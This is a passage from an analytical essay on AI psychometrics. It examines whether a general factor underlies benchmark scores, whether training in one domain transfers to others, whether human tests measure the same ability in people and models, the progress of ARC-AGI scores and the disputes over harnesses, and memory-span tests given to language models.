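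The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Since newer models tend to be better at everything, Krakauer then removed the effect of release date. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in a benchmark's scores. With its effect removed, the first component's share fell to 77%, but all ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71.

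So newer models beating older ones doesn't fully explain the general factor. This doesn't settle whether we are in the contingent world or the deep one. In the contingent world, a company with more money and staff than its rivals could beat them at everything in the same month. In the deep world, the single ability would itself rise over time, so controlling for release date would remove part of the ability along with the confound.

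Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed each one separately, using the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He describes this as the rise and fall of the general factor. In the second period, all the companies were training larger models on more data, so their models improved on everything together. The companies then began to specialise, for instance in coding or long chains of reasoning, and their models' profiles diverged.

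### How much the four periods can show

The 64% comes from four models, which is too few to support any conclusion. If the scores of four models on four tests were random numbers, the square of the correlation between any two tests would average 1/3 (in general, 1 divided by one less than the number of models). The correlation table has four 1s on its diagonal and twelve other entries, so the squares of all its entries would add up to 4 + 12 × 1/3 = 8 on average.

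That total is also the sum of the squared eigenvalues, while the eigenvalues themselves add up to 4. The largest eigenvalue must therefore average between 8 / 4 = 2 and the square root of 8, or 2.83, which is 50% to 71% of 4. Four unrelated tests would thus give a first component about as large as the one Krakauer found. He acknowledges that this period is too small for his significance test and calls the result descriptive.

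He also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for this period, which he takes as a sign that a second factor was emerging. That value is impossible, because the eigenvalues sum to 4 and the first component accounts for 64% of that, or 2.56, leaving only 1.44 for all the others. The error probably comes from mixing two formulas, one that divides by the number of models and one that divides by one less. With four models, this inflates every eigenvalue by a third. The corrected value is 1.41, still above the usual cut-off of 1. For the first period, the same correction reduces the second eigenvalue from 1.24 to 0.83, below the cut-off. When Krakauer compared his eigenvalues with those from shuffled data, he found a significant first factor in all seven samples he could test and a significant second factor in none.

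The drop from 92% to 80% is based on more models, eight and then seven, and a similar drop, from 92% to 77%, appears when GPQA Diamond is included. Krakauer argues that release date cannot explain the drop, because models from the same period came out only months apart. But the second period lasted 13 months and the third only six. A longer period usually contains a wider range of models, which raises correlations. The benchmarks were also becoming easier for the models. Once most models score near the top of a test, the remaining differences are largely luck, which does not correlate across tests. Specialisation is therefore one of several possible causes of the drop.

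Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports 28 positive correlations among six benchmarks, but six benchmarks make only 15 pairs. The 28 pairs come from a set of eight benchmarks, in which the lowest correlation is 0.42. In the set of six, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, correlate at 0.04, so the correlations are less uniform than the text's range of 0.42 to 0.96 suggests. Krakauer also writes that the effective dimensionality of the five-benchmark data rose to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived, but the eigenvalues for all 19 models give 1.2, close to a single dimension.

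He also finds that the first component "rotates", meaning that its weights change, when DeepSeek's V3 model is added to the sample. He interprets this as a change in what general ability means for AI. But the rotation is only 6.4 degrees, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.994 between the old and new weights, so the two components would rank models in almost the same order.

### Negative correlations that arithmetic produces

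To look for trade-offs between skills, Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five sets of scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He concludes that, once the general factor is removed, models gain one skill at the expense of another.

Subtracting the component would produce an average close to this even if there were no trade-offs. The first component here gives nearly the same weight to all five tests, so subtracting it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. For example, if a model has standardised scores of 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, subtracting its average of 1.0 leaves 0.2, −0.2, 0, 0.1 and −0.1. These leftovers add up to zero, as they must for every model, because the scores above the average balance those below it.

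The general result follows from that sum. Call the number of tests K, and suppose the leftovers on each test have the same variance, v, and those on each pair of tests have an average covariance of c. (Covariance is correlation before dividing by the spread of the scores.) The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. Since the sum here is always zero, its variance is zero too:

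K × v + K × (K − 1) × c = 0

Dividing by K and rearranging gives c = −v / (K − 1). The average correlation is c / v, or

−1 / (K − 1)

For five tests this is −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found, so his average provides very little evidence about trade-offs. For four tests it is −0.33, so it is also unsurprising that all four pairs whose signs clearly stayed the same from the second period to the third were negative.

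After the first component is removed, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at +0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at −0.80. This suggests two clusters, one of hard reasoning problems and one of routine step-by-step work, much like the broad abilities below the general factor in people. But the clusters concern only the 10% of variance outside the first component, and the hard-reasoning cluster was unstable. The correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from +0.92 in the second period to +0.13 in the third, with seven models in each.

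A negative leftover correlation also doesn't mean that getting better at one task makes a model worse at another. When Krakauer removed only the effect of release date, even GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at +0.47. Models that did well for their release date on one usually did well on the other, though less reliably than for other pairs.

### Model size, shared data and near-copies

Release dates affect both which benchmarks seem related and how strongly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from 2019 to 2025 and so should correlate with other benchmarks more strongly than Fiction.liveBench, a reading benchmark that covers only models released since December 2024. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* tried to group Epoch's benchmarks by content, but its first groups reflected when the benchmarks came out, and therefore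 which models had taken them.

Model size could have a similar effect, since larger models tend to do better on most tasks. Kearns (2025) tested this in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult questions ranging from logic to sarcasm. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters. He then calculated how the differences between actual and predicted scores correlated across tasks.

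The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue dropped by a fifth. Size therefore accounts for part of the general factor, but the correlations that remain are about as strong as those between human tests. Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much text they trained on, and that could affect all their scores.

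Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a proxy for model size. In his data, an ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. He then used a statistical model in which ability depends on model size and scores follow an S-shaped curve. It split the shared variance among three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

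However, his model adds both an S-shaped curve and size. Kearns also ran a version with the curve but without size, and its main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. His factors could also correlate with one another, so finding three of them does not rule out a general factor. Kearns notes that his data can't establish causation. If a single ability does underlie the scores, adding parameters might be one of the main ways of raising it, and size would then be a cause of the general factor rather than a rival explanation.

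Another possibility, which Krakauer raises, is that models resemble each other because they learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Text that every model trains on cannot explain why some do better than others. But a model trained on a larger share of the same web will encounter more law, chemistry and computer code, and may improve at all three even if learning one does not help with the others. This explanation applies Thomson's sampling theory to documents instead of mental processes. Developers also know the benchmarks and tune their models to do well on them, so a company that puts more effort into this may raise many scores together.

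Near-copies among the models affect the precision of the correlations more than their size. Including every model ten times would leave the correlations unchanged, although uneven copying gives popular families extra weight. The leaderboard Kearns used had 4,395 models but only 64 distinct architectures, or about 70 models for each. A correlation of 0.64 would have a typical sampling error of about 0.01 if all the models were independent, and about 0.07 if there were only 64 independent cases. The true error is probably between the two, because models with the same architecture can be trained differently.

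### Training in one domain and testing in others

Experiments on training avoid most of these problems because they compare a model with itself before and after a known change. Several groups have done this using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Practice in one subject should raise scores in all subjects in the deep world, but only in that subject in the contingent world.

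Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of Alibaba's small model Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from a single domain. The domains were mathematics, science, logic (puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth) and a mixed set of other puzzles. The table shows the change in score on each test, in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
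|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on each subject raised scores on every test, which favours the idea that a single ability underlies them all. But the average gain was 39 points when the training and test subjects matched and 12 when they didn't. Logic training also raised the mathematics score almost as much as mathematics training did, while mathematics training raised the logic score by only 9 points, compared with 77 from logic training. A single ability could explain this pattern only if the tests differed greatly in how much they depend on it.

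Some of the gains from training on other domains may not involve reasoning. The untrained model scored about 10% on the science test, where guessing among four options gives 25%, so it was probably failing to give answers in a form the checking program accepted. After mathematics training it scored 19.6%, still below guessing. Learning to finish an answer properly would help on almost any test and could look like a rise in general ability.

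Yang and colleagues also trained models on two domains in turn. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test, but further training on mathematics cut this to 25.4%. A model trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8%. Losses like this are hard to explain if training can only raise a single ability.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found the same lopsided pattern, using 3,000 problems from each of six domains. Mathematics, coding and science scores rose after training in other domains. Scores on logic, questions about tables, and predicting what a piece of code would do improved meaningfully only after training in the same domain. The pattern held when the researchers trained until scores levelled off and repeated the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter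 model that followed instructions better from the start.

They suggest that the difference comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mathematics, code and science are common in that text, so almost any later practice brings out skills the model already has. Skills that are rare in the text have to be learned from scratch. On this explanation, even the broad gains in mathematics fit the contingent world, because the developer had already trained the model on mathematics during pretraining.

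In other results, training on one kind of task sometimes improved performance on other kinds and sometimes did not. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically generated problems, training on algorithmic tasks improved algebra by 29.1% and geometry by 22.3%. Training on games improved algebra by 21.8%, even though the models hardly got better at the games. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that small models trained only on mathematics performed the same or slightly better on general reasoning and coding.

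The most recent experiment suggests the outcome also depends on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave the same 48,000 mathematics problems to Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table shows some scores before and after, in per cent.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
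| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

After the mathematics training, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics and Gemma on four, and their scores moved in opposite directions on eight. Some of these changes are small enough to be chance. But if mathematics training raised a single ability, neither model should have lost 8 points on a test, as Qwen did on tool use and Gemma on common sense about time. Targeted data had a clearer effect. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training raised its score on a set of competition programming tasks from 23.6% to 30.2%.

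Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain this mixture of gains and losses by the methods Qwen used to solve problems. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the model before and after training, and sorted the answers by method. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Training had made the model favour certain methods, such as searching a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. In their mathematical account, performance on a task improves if the favoured methods work on it and declines if the task needs a method the model now rarely tries.

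This account falls between Epoch's two worlds. Tasks improve together to the extent that they call for the same methods, so abilities overlap only partly. This resembles theories of human intelligence in which test scores correlate because the tests draw on overlapping processes. It could also explain the differences between Qwen and Gemma, since models that start with different tendencies would not benefit equally from the same training.

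On balance, these experiments favour the contingent world, with some real transfer between related skills. But they tested models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, and larger models may transfer more. They also began after pretraining, which is when early language models improved on many tasks without special work on each. A fairer test of the deep world would remove one subject from the pretraining text and measure how much skill in that subject developed anyway. Epoch proposes the easier test of finding a benchmark for something unusual and checking whether it correlates with the rest. However, outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure that any task is unusual for it.

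## Whether a test score means the same for a person and an AI system

A researcher who claims that a model reasons as well as a typical graduate has to compare its test score with people's scores. That comparison assumes the test measures the same ability in the model and in people, and critics of AI testing think this assumption has little support.

### The case against giving human tests to AI

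Psychologists build a test for a particular group, such as English-speaking adults. They try out questions on a sample of that group, drop the ones that work badly and use the rest to predict how other members will behave. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that a score loses its meaning when the test-taker is a language model, because every step relied on answers from people. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number but a reading of 0 would not indicate death.

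The critics argue that a human test may fail for AI models because their answers depend less on the tested ability than people's answers do, or because the ability has no counterpart in a model at all. Either failure can mislead the public. Sühr and colleagues mention the publicity about AI passing the bar exam, and three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing court cases that an AI system had invented.

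They also warn that human-like scores can be meaningless. Personality questionnaires include some reversed statements, where agreeing lowers the score. If half the statements are reversed, a program that answers 4 out of 5 every time gets 4 on one half and 2 on the other, an average of 3. People's averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 across five traits, so the program would look like an ordinary person even though its answers didn't depend on the statements.

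Tests written for AI have similar problems. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Pairs of reviewers who rated the same article agreed only moderately.

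The same score can support different predictions for a person and a language model. One example from Bean and colleagues is AIME, an American mathematics competition. It bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A person who does well can probably handle larger numbers too, on paper. Bean and colleagues point out that language models struggle with larger numbers, so a model's good AIME score would not predict how well it handles them.

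### What measurement invariance requires

The formal condition for comparing groups is measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues use a definition that Meredith published in 1993, in which a test score X is invariant if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every ability level y and every group g. Here ξ is the ability the test is meant to measure, and F gives the probability of scoring at or below any particular value. In other words, once we know a test-taker's ability, learning which group they belong to tells us nothing more about their likely score. The groups can still differ in average ability.

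Researchers usually check the condition with a simple model of the score:

X = α + λξ + ε

The intercept α is the expected score at an ability of zero, λ is the loading and ε is random error. If people and AI systems have the same loading, an extra unit of ability adds the same number of points in both groups. Comparing their scores directly also requires equal intercepts. If the intercept were 20 points lower for AI systems, a model would score 20 points below an equally able person.

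Sühr and colleagues estimated how strongly a questionnaire item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things loads on open-mindedness. The loading was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4, so the trait explains 36% of the variance in people's answers but only 6% in GPT-4's.

This is weak evidence about ability tests, partly because the item measures personality. Also, running one model 100 times is more like questioning one person 100 times than questioning 100 people, so most of the variation was probably random. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, which the researchers had to drop. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. But other studies of personality scales also found problems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes work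 in which models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites.

### Equal ability, different odds

For questions with right and wrong answers, the simplest model is the Rasch model, which *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) uses to compare language models with people. The probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. This is the curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the slope fixed at 1.

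Suppose a person and an AI model both have an ability of 1 and take a ten-question test. Nine questions have a difficulty of 0 for both, so the person and the model each have a 73% chance of getting each one right. The tenth question is whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. Its difficulty is 0 for people but 2 for models, perhaps because models lose detail when they process images. The person again has a 73% chance, but the model's chance is 1 / (1 + e^1), or 27%.

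Psychologists call this differential item functioning. It has little effect on the expected totals, which are 7.3 for the person and 6.8 for the model. An analyst could spot the unfair question because the other nine show that the two test-takers are equally able.

If all ten questions were 2 units harder for models, the model's expected total would fall to 2.7. A model with an ability of −1 would have the same expected total on a fair test, because the formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. The answers alone could not show whether the model was less able or the whole test was harder for models. Telling these apart would require outside evidence, such as how well the person and the model do the work that the test is supposed to predict.

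### Where people and models find different questions hard

Individual questions can fail to measure what they are meant to. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a 21-question physics test. On one question, the model chose a wrong answer in 97% of attempts, while 87% of 267 first-year physics students answered correctly. The study attributes the model's failure to the English translation it received.

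The study did not match the model and the students on ability, but low ability is unlikely to explain the result. A drop from an 87% chance of success to 3% is 5.4 units on the Rasch scale. A test-taker that far below the average student would fail almost every question on which students do this well.

If a test were invariant under the Rasch model, the same questions would be hard for people and AI models. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared the probability that models gave to the correct answer with the share of people who answered correctly. The highest correlations were between 0.32 and 0.56, for one set of reading questions. Some models were more confident on questions that people found harder. In mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between human ratings of difficulty and difficulty estimated from the answers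 of 35 models. Ratings are a rough guide to how many people would fail a question, so this figure probably understates the agreement between people and models.

*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models reproduce much of the human order of question difficulty on tests in some subjects and much less in others. Researchers therefore have to check invariance separately for each test.

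Invariance can fail even among AI results. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how difficult questions were for language models in English and in other languages. In MGSM, a set of translated school mathematics problems, 48% of the questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The average shift was 1.14 units, enough to lower a 50% chance of success to 24%.

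Total scores can also mislead when a test gives subjects unequal weight. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU has 1,763 law questions but only 303 chemistry questions. A model that improved by 10 percentage points in law would gain about 176 correct answers, so its total score would rise even if it dropped 50 points in chemistry and lost about 152.

### A paper that declares the human framework incompatible

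Some critics reject human ability lists for AI altogether. In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) claims to show that Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is fundamentally incompatible with language models. Reddy gave models questions on fluid reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing, and had each answer marked in two ways. A program gave credit only for exact matches with the expected answer, while a second language model judged whether the answer contained the right idea. The two sets of marks correlated at only 0.175.

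That correlation compares two ways of marking the same answers. Reddy reports no results from human test-takers, so the correlation cannot show whether a question works differently for people and models. If the expected answer is "Paris", the program gives no credit for a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. A person who wrote the same sentence would also lose the mark, and a better marking program would fix the problem without any change to CHC theory.

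The results for knowledge questions suggest a marking error. Every model got 100% from the exact-match program but only 25% to 62% from the judge. An answer that exactly matches the expected one must contain the right idea, so at least one set of marks is wrong. The abstract reports exact-match accuracy near zero on these questions and then, in the next sentence, 100%. The Paris answer, Reddy's example of the problem, scored zero for exact matching in a section where every answer supposedly matched. The printed instructions to the judge also give a score of 1.0 to both correct and incorrect answers.

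The knowledge section also lowers the overall correlation. In the other three sections, the two sets of marks correlated at 0.69, 0.36 and 0.33. Pooling those sections with the knowledge section, where one set of marks never varies, hides most of this agreement, much as pooling people and AI systems distorted the correlation in the earlier example of opposite profiles.

Reddy also presents a "theorem" about the general factor in language models:

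g_LLM = f(training data correlations, architecture constraints, prompt sensitivity, tokenisation artefacts)

He adds that this shares nothing with human *g*, but he gives no proof, measures none of the four quantities and does not run a factor analysis. The equation is a definition, so someone else could define the factor to include efficiency in processing information, which Ilić and Gignac think people and models may share, and reach the opposite conclusion.

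Reddy's last argument is that the probability of eight models all getting perfect scores on 50 questions by chance is (1/2^50)^8, or about 10^−120, so the human framework must be invalid. This calculation assumes that each model has a 50% chance of getting each question right. If that chance were 99.9%, all eight would get perfect scores with probability 0.999^400, or 67%. People also get identical perfect scores on very easy tests. The perfect scores here are suspicious because the judge disagreed with them, which suggests faulty marking.

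### People and models on four axes

Researchers can also put people and AI models in the same statistical analysis. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab first did this by adding human scores to a single scale like the ECI. It cautioned that a model that scores the same as human experts on that scale matches their accuracy only on fixed sets of benchmark questions.

The lab had to leave eight benchmarks that people find easy out of its single-scale analysis, because the scale could not fit tests that are easy for people and hard for models. Average people score 77% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, while skilled people from other fields score 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly worse than guessing. Many models do worse than people on ARC-AGI and better on GPQA Diamond, and a single scale cannot rank people both above and below the same models.

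Its four-axis version, from September 2026, gives every test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has a difficulty d, a score from guessing c, and four loadings, a₁ to a₄, for how much each ability counts. Written out, the expected score is

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

An invented example shows why this works better. Suppose a puzzle test has a difficulty of 2, gives no credit for guessing and depends only on the first ability, with a loading of 2. A person whose first ability is 2 has an exponent term of 2 × 2 − 2 = 2 and an expected score of 88%. A model whose first ability is 0.5 has an exponent term of 2 × 0.5 − 2 = −1 and an expected score of 27%.

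A four-option science test also has a difficulty of 2, but it depends only on the second ability, again with a loading of 2. The person's second ability is 0, which gives 2 × 0 − 2 = −2 and an expected score of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.12, or 34%. The model's second ability is 3, which gives 2 × 3 − 2 = 4 and an expected score of 99%. The model therefore scores higher on this test, although the person scores higher on the other one.

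The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most exclusively. The table shows where the lab placed the best models in late August 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
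| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unclear, as no recent models took these tests |

The models' lead on the science axis is easy to over-interpret. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, the best model scored 81% and experts scored 43%. But the lab notes that scores on such tests depend more on broad recall across a whole field than on the ability to do research. The lab places every model since 2023 above the human groups on this axis, which would be clearly wrong as a ranking of scientists.

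People's positions are less certain than they appear in the table. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the lab relied on strong assumptions, including that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. No expert group in the lab's data took ARC-AGI or ARC-AGI-2, so the experts' lead in fluid intelligence depends heavily on this assumption.

Even with the assumptions, four of the ten runs fit the scores equally well but placed people differently. In those runs, people were on average 0.7 units higher on the fluid axis and 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis. The best models had not yet reached average people in fluid intelligence but were close to passing every human group in agentic work.

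The equation also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, contrary to the argument that a single bottleneck limits performance. The lab tried a version in which doing well on a test requires all the relevant abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. With so few scores, that failure doesn't show which version is right.

The index also doesn't resolve the validity critics' objection, because it assumes measurement invariance within the four axes by giving each benchmark the same difficulty and loadings for people and models. If models did badly on picture puzzles only because they have trouble reading images, the analysis would count that as lower fluid intelligence.

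### How quickly the ARC-AGI gap closed

A comparison with people can also go out of date within months. The average person scores 60% on ARC-AGI-2. Fourati cited scores of about 10% and 18% for two versions of GPT-5, a 2025 model. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The next version, ARC-AGI-3, was meant to be harder for AI. It consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people had solved all 135 games and every leading model scored below 1%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives scores of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and then 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 raised the record to 30.2% in July, and GPT-6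 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

These percentages measure how efficiently the AI system played compared with a person, not the share of games it solved. The score for each level is the ratio of the person's number of actions to the system's, squared, up to a maximum of 1. If the person needed 10 actions and the system 100, the system gets 1%. A system that finished every level with 26% more actions than the person would score about 63%.

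The human baseline in this formula is the second-best of ten first-time players, so a typical player would also score below 100%. A system can therefore outplay most people without scoring 100%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at several reasoning levels.

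| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies because it treats them alike. For comparing models with people, the Provider Adapter harness is closer to the conditions of a human player, who remembers at least some of their reasoning from one move to the next. With that harness, there was almost no gap between Astra and human players.

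The argument over harnesses began with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that the model scored 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3 after two settings were changed, compared with the official 7.8%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, the creator of ARC-AGI, accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use but ruled out software built for the benchmark. The settings may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a threefold improvement in its title, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%.

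### Learned achievement or fluid reasoning

Ilić and Gignac could not tell whether their AI scores reflected intelligence or learned achievement, and researchers still disagree. The question is whether models solve unfamiliar problems (fluid ability, in human terms) or apply what they learned in training (crystallised ability). The same test can measure one ability in people and the other in a model. For example, pattern puzzles test fluid reasoning in someone who has rarely seen any, but a model may have trained on thousands of similar ones.

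Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a program's high score on a human intelligence test can reflect its developers' reasoning, because they can study the test, work out a general solution to its puzzles and write that solution into the program. He concluded that tests of general ability in AI should ignore crystallised abilities and measure how well a system acquires new skills. The ARC-AGI tests are an attempt to do that, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as measures of "passive fluid intelligence".

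Evidence from ARC-AGI suggests that an AI system's score can partly reflect what it has already learned. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness designed for it, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize also noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think named the colours of ARC puzzles in its reasoning, although its input contained only numbers. The model had evidently learned the usual colour code in training, which doesn't show that it had memorised the answers.

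Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3 is also open to question because Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games. Guanghan Ning tested this with Witness, his private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but his results can't show what data Anthropic used.

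Supporters of the fluid reasoning view can point to how the models played. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. The model solved five games that no AI model had solved before, and translated some tasks into algebra. Astra wrote the rules of unfamiliar games as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Its scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish, so it could not have looked up the solutions.

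This evidence makes it unlikely that the models only retrieve stored answers. But training could have taught them a general routine for these games, such as trying each control, writing down what changes and then planning a route. Using that routine on a new game takes both learned skill and fluid reasoning, as it does when an experienced player picks up a new video game. The human scores came from first-time players, so a model with this training is more like an experienced player than like the people in the comparison.

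Witness is more informative on this point than another high ARC-AGI-3 score would be, because it measures how much of an improvement carries over to games with different rules. Ning's comparison predates Astra, so it doesn't show whether Astra's much higher scores carry over any better.

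## Whether a long context window works like a large working memory

Besides practice on similar games, an AI model may have another advantage over a first-time human player. Its context window can hold every earlier move, while the person has to remember them. If the window works like human working memory, a model that accepts a million tokens should do far better than people on any task that strains memory. The extra capacity will help much less if the bottleneck argument is right, because something other than storage limits the models.

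Human memory tests often measure several abilities at once, but a model can have some of these without the others. Suppose a model receives hundreds of pages of a company's records. It can store the text if it fits in the window. To find an item, it has to locate, say, the page with one manager's start date. Manipulating items amid distraction is harder. To work out who ran the Leeds office in March, the model has to combine several handovers and ignore the managers of other offices. A model may also need to hold information that appears nowhere in the text, such as a number it has chosen but not stated. The size of the window guarantees only storage, so researchers have to test the other abilities directly.

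### How a model looks back at its input

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built around an operation called attention. For each token it processes, the model gives every earlier position in the text a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. The weight of a position is

e^(its score) / (the sum of e^(score) over all positions)

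Suppose the letter the model needs has a score of 3 and two other letters each have a score of 1. Since e³ is 20.1 and e¹ is 2.7, the needed letter gets a weight of 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7 + 2.7), or 79%, and the others get about 11% each. The average is mostly the needed letter, with a little of the other two mixed in.

A transformer repeats this operation across a stack of layers, each with several attention heads that compute their own weights. Every head adds its output to a running record for the current position, and later layers read from that record.

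A model's input does not fade with time, so it still contains the first digit of a list when the last one arrives. If a model fails a short memory test, the cause must therefore be how it retrieves or uses the information.

### Fifty digits forwards and fifteen backwards

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave a set of classic memory tests to six open models from 2024. The models came in two sizes from each of three families (Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2) and had between 7 and 72 billion parameters. Because small changes in wording can change a model's answers, the researchers wrote 30 versions of the prompts.

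Two of the tests are complex spans, in which people remember one thing while doing another. In operation span, the test-taker alternates between checking whether an equation is correct and seeing a number to remember, then recalls all the numbers. Reading span uses sentences and words instead. The n-back test is a single-stream version of dual n-back. The test-taker compares each letter with the one n places earlier. The table gives the range across the six models and rough human averages from other studies.

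| Test | Six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 50 digits | 99 to 100% | 0% |
| Reversing 15 digits | 0 to 83% | 0% |
| Operation span | 92 to 99% | 53% |
| Reading span | 66 to 98% | 48% |
| 1-back | 76 to 99% | 98% |
| 2-back | 68 to 89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67 to 85% | 75% |

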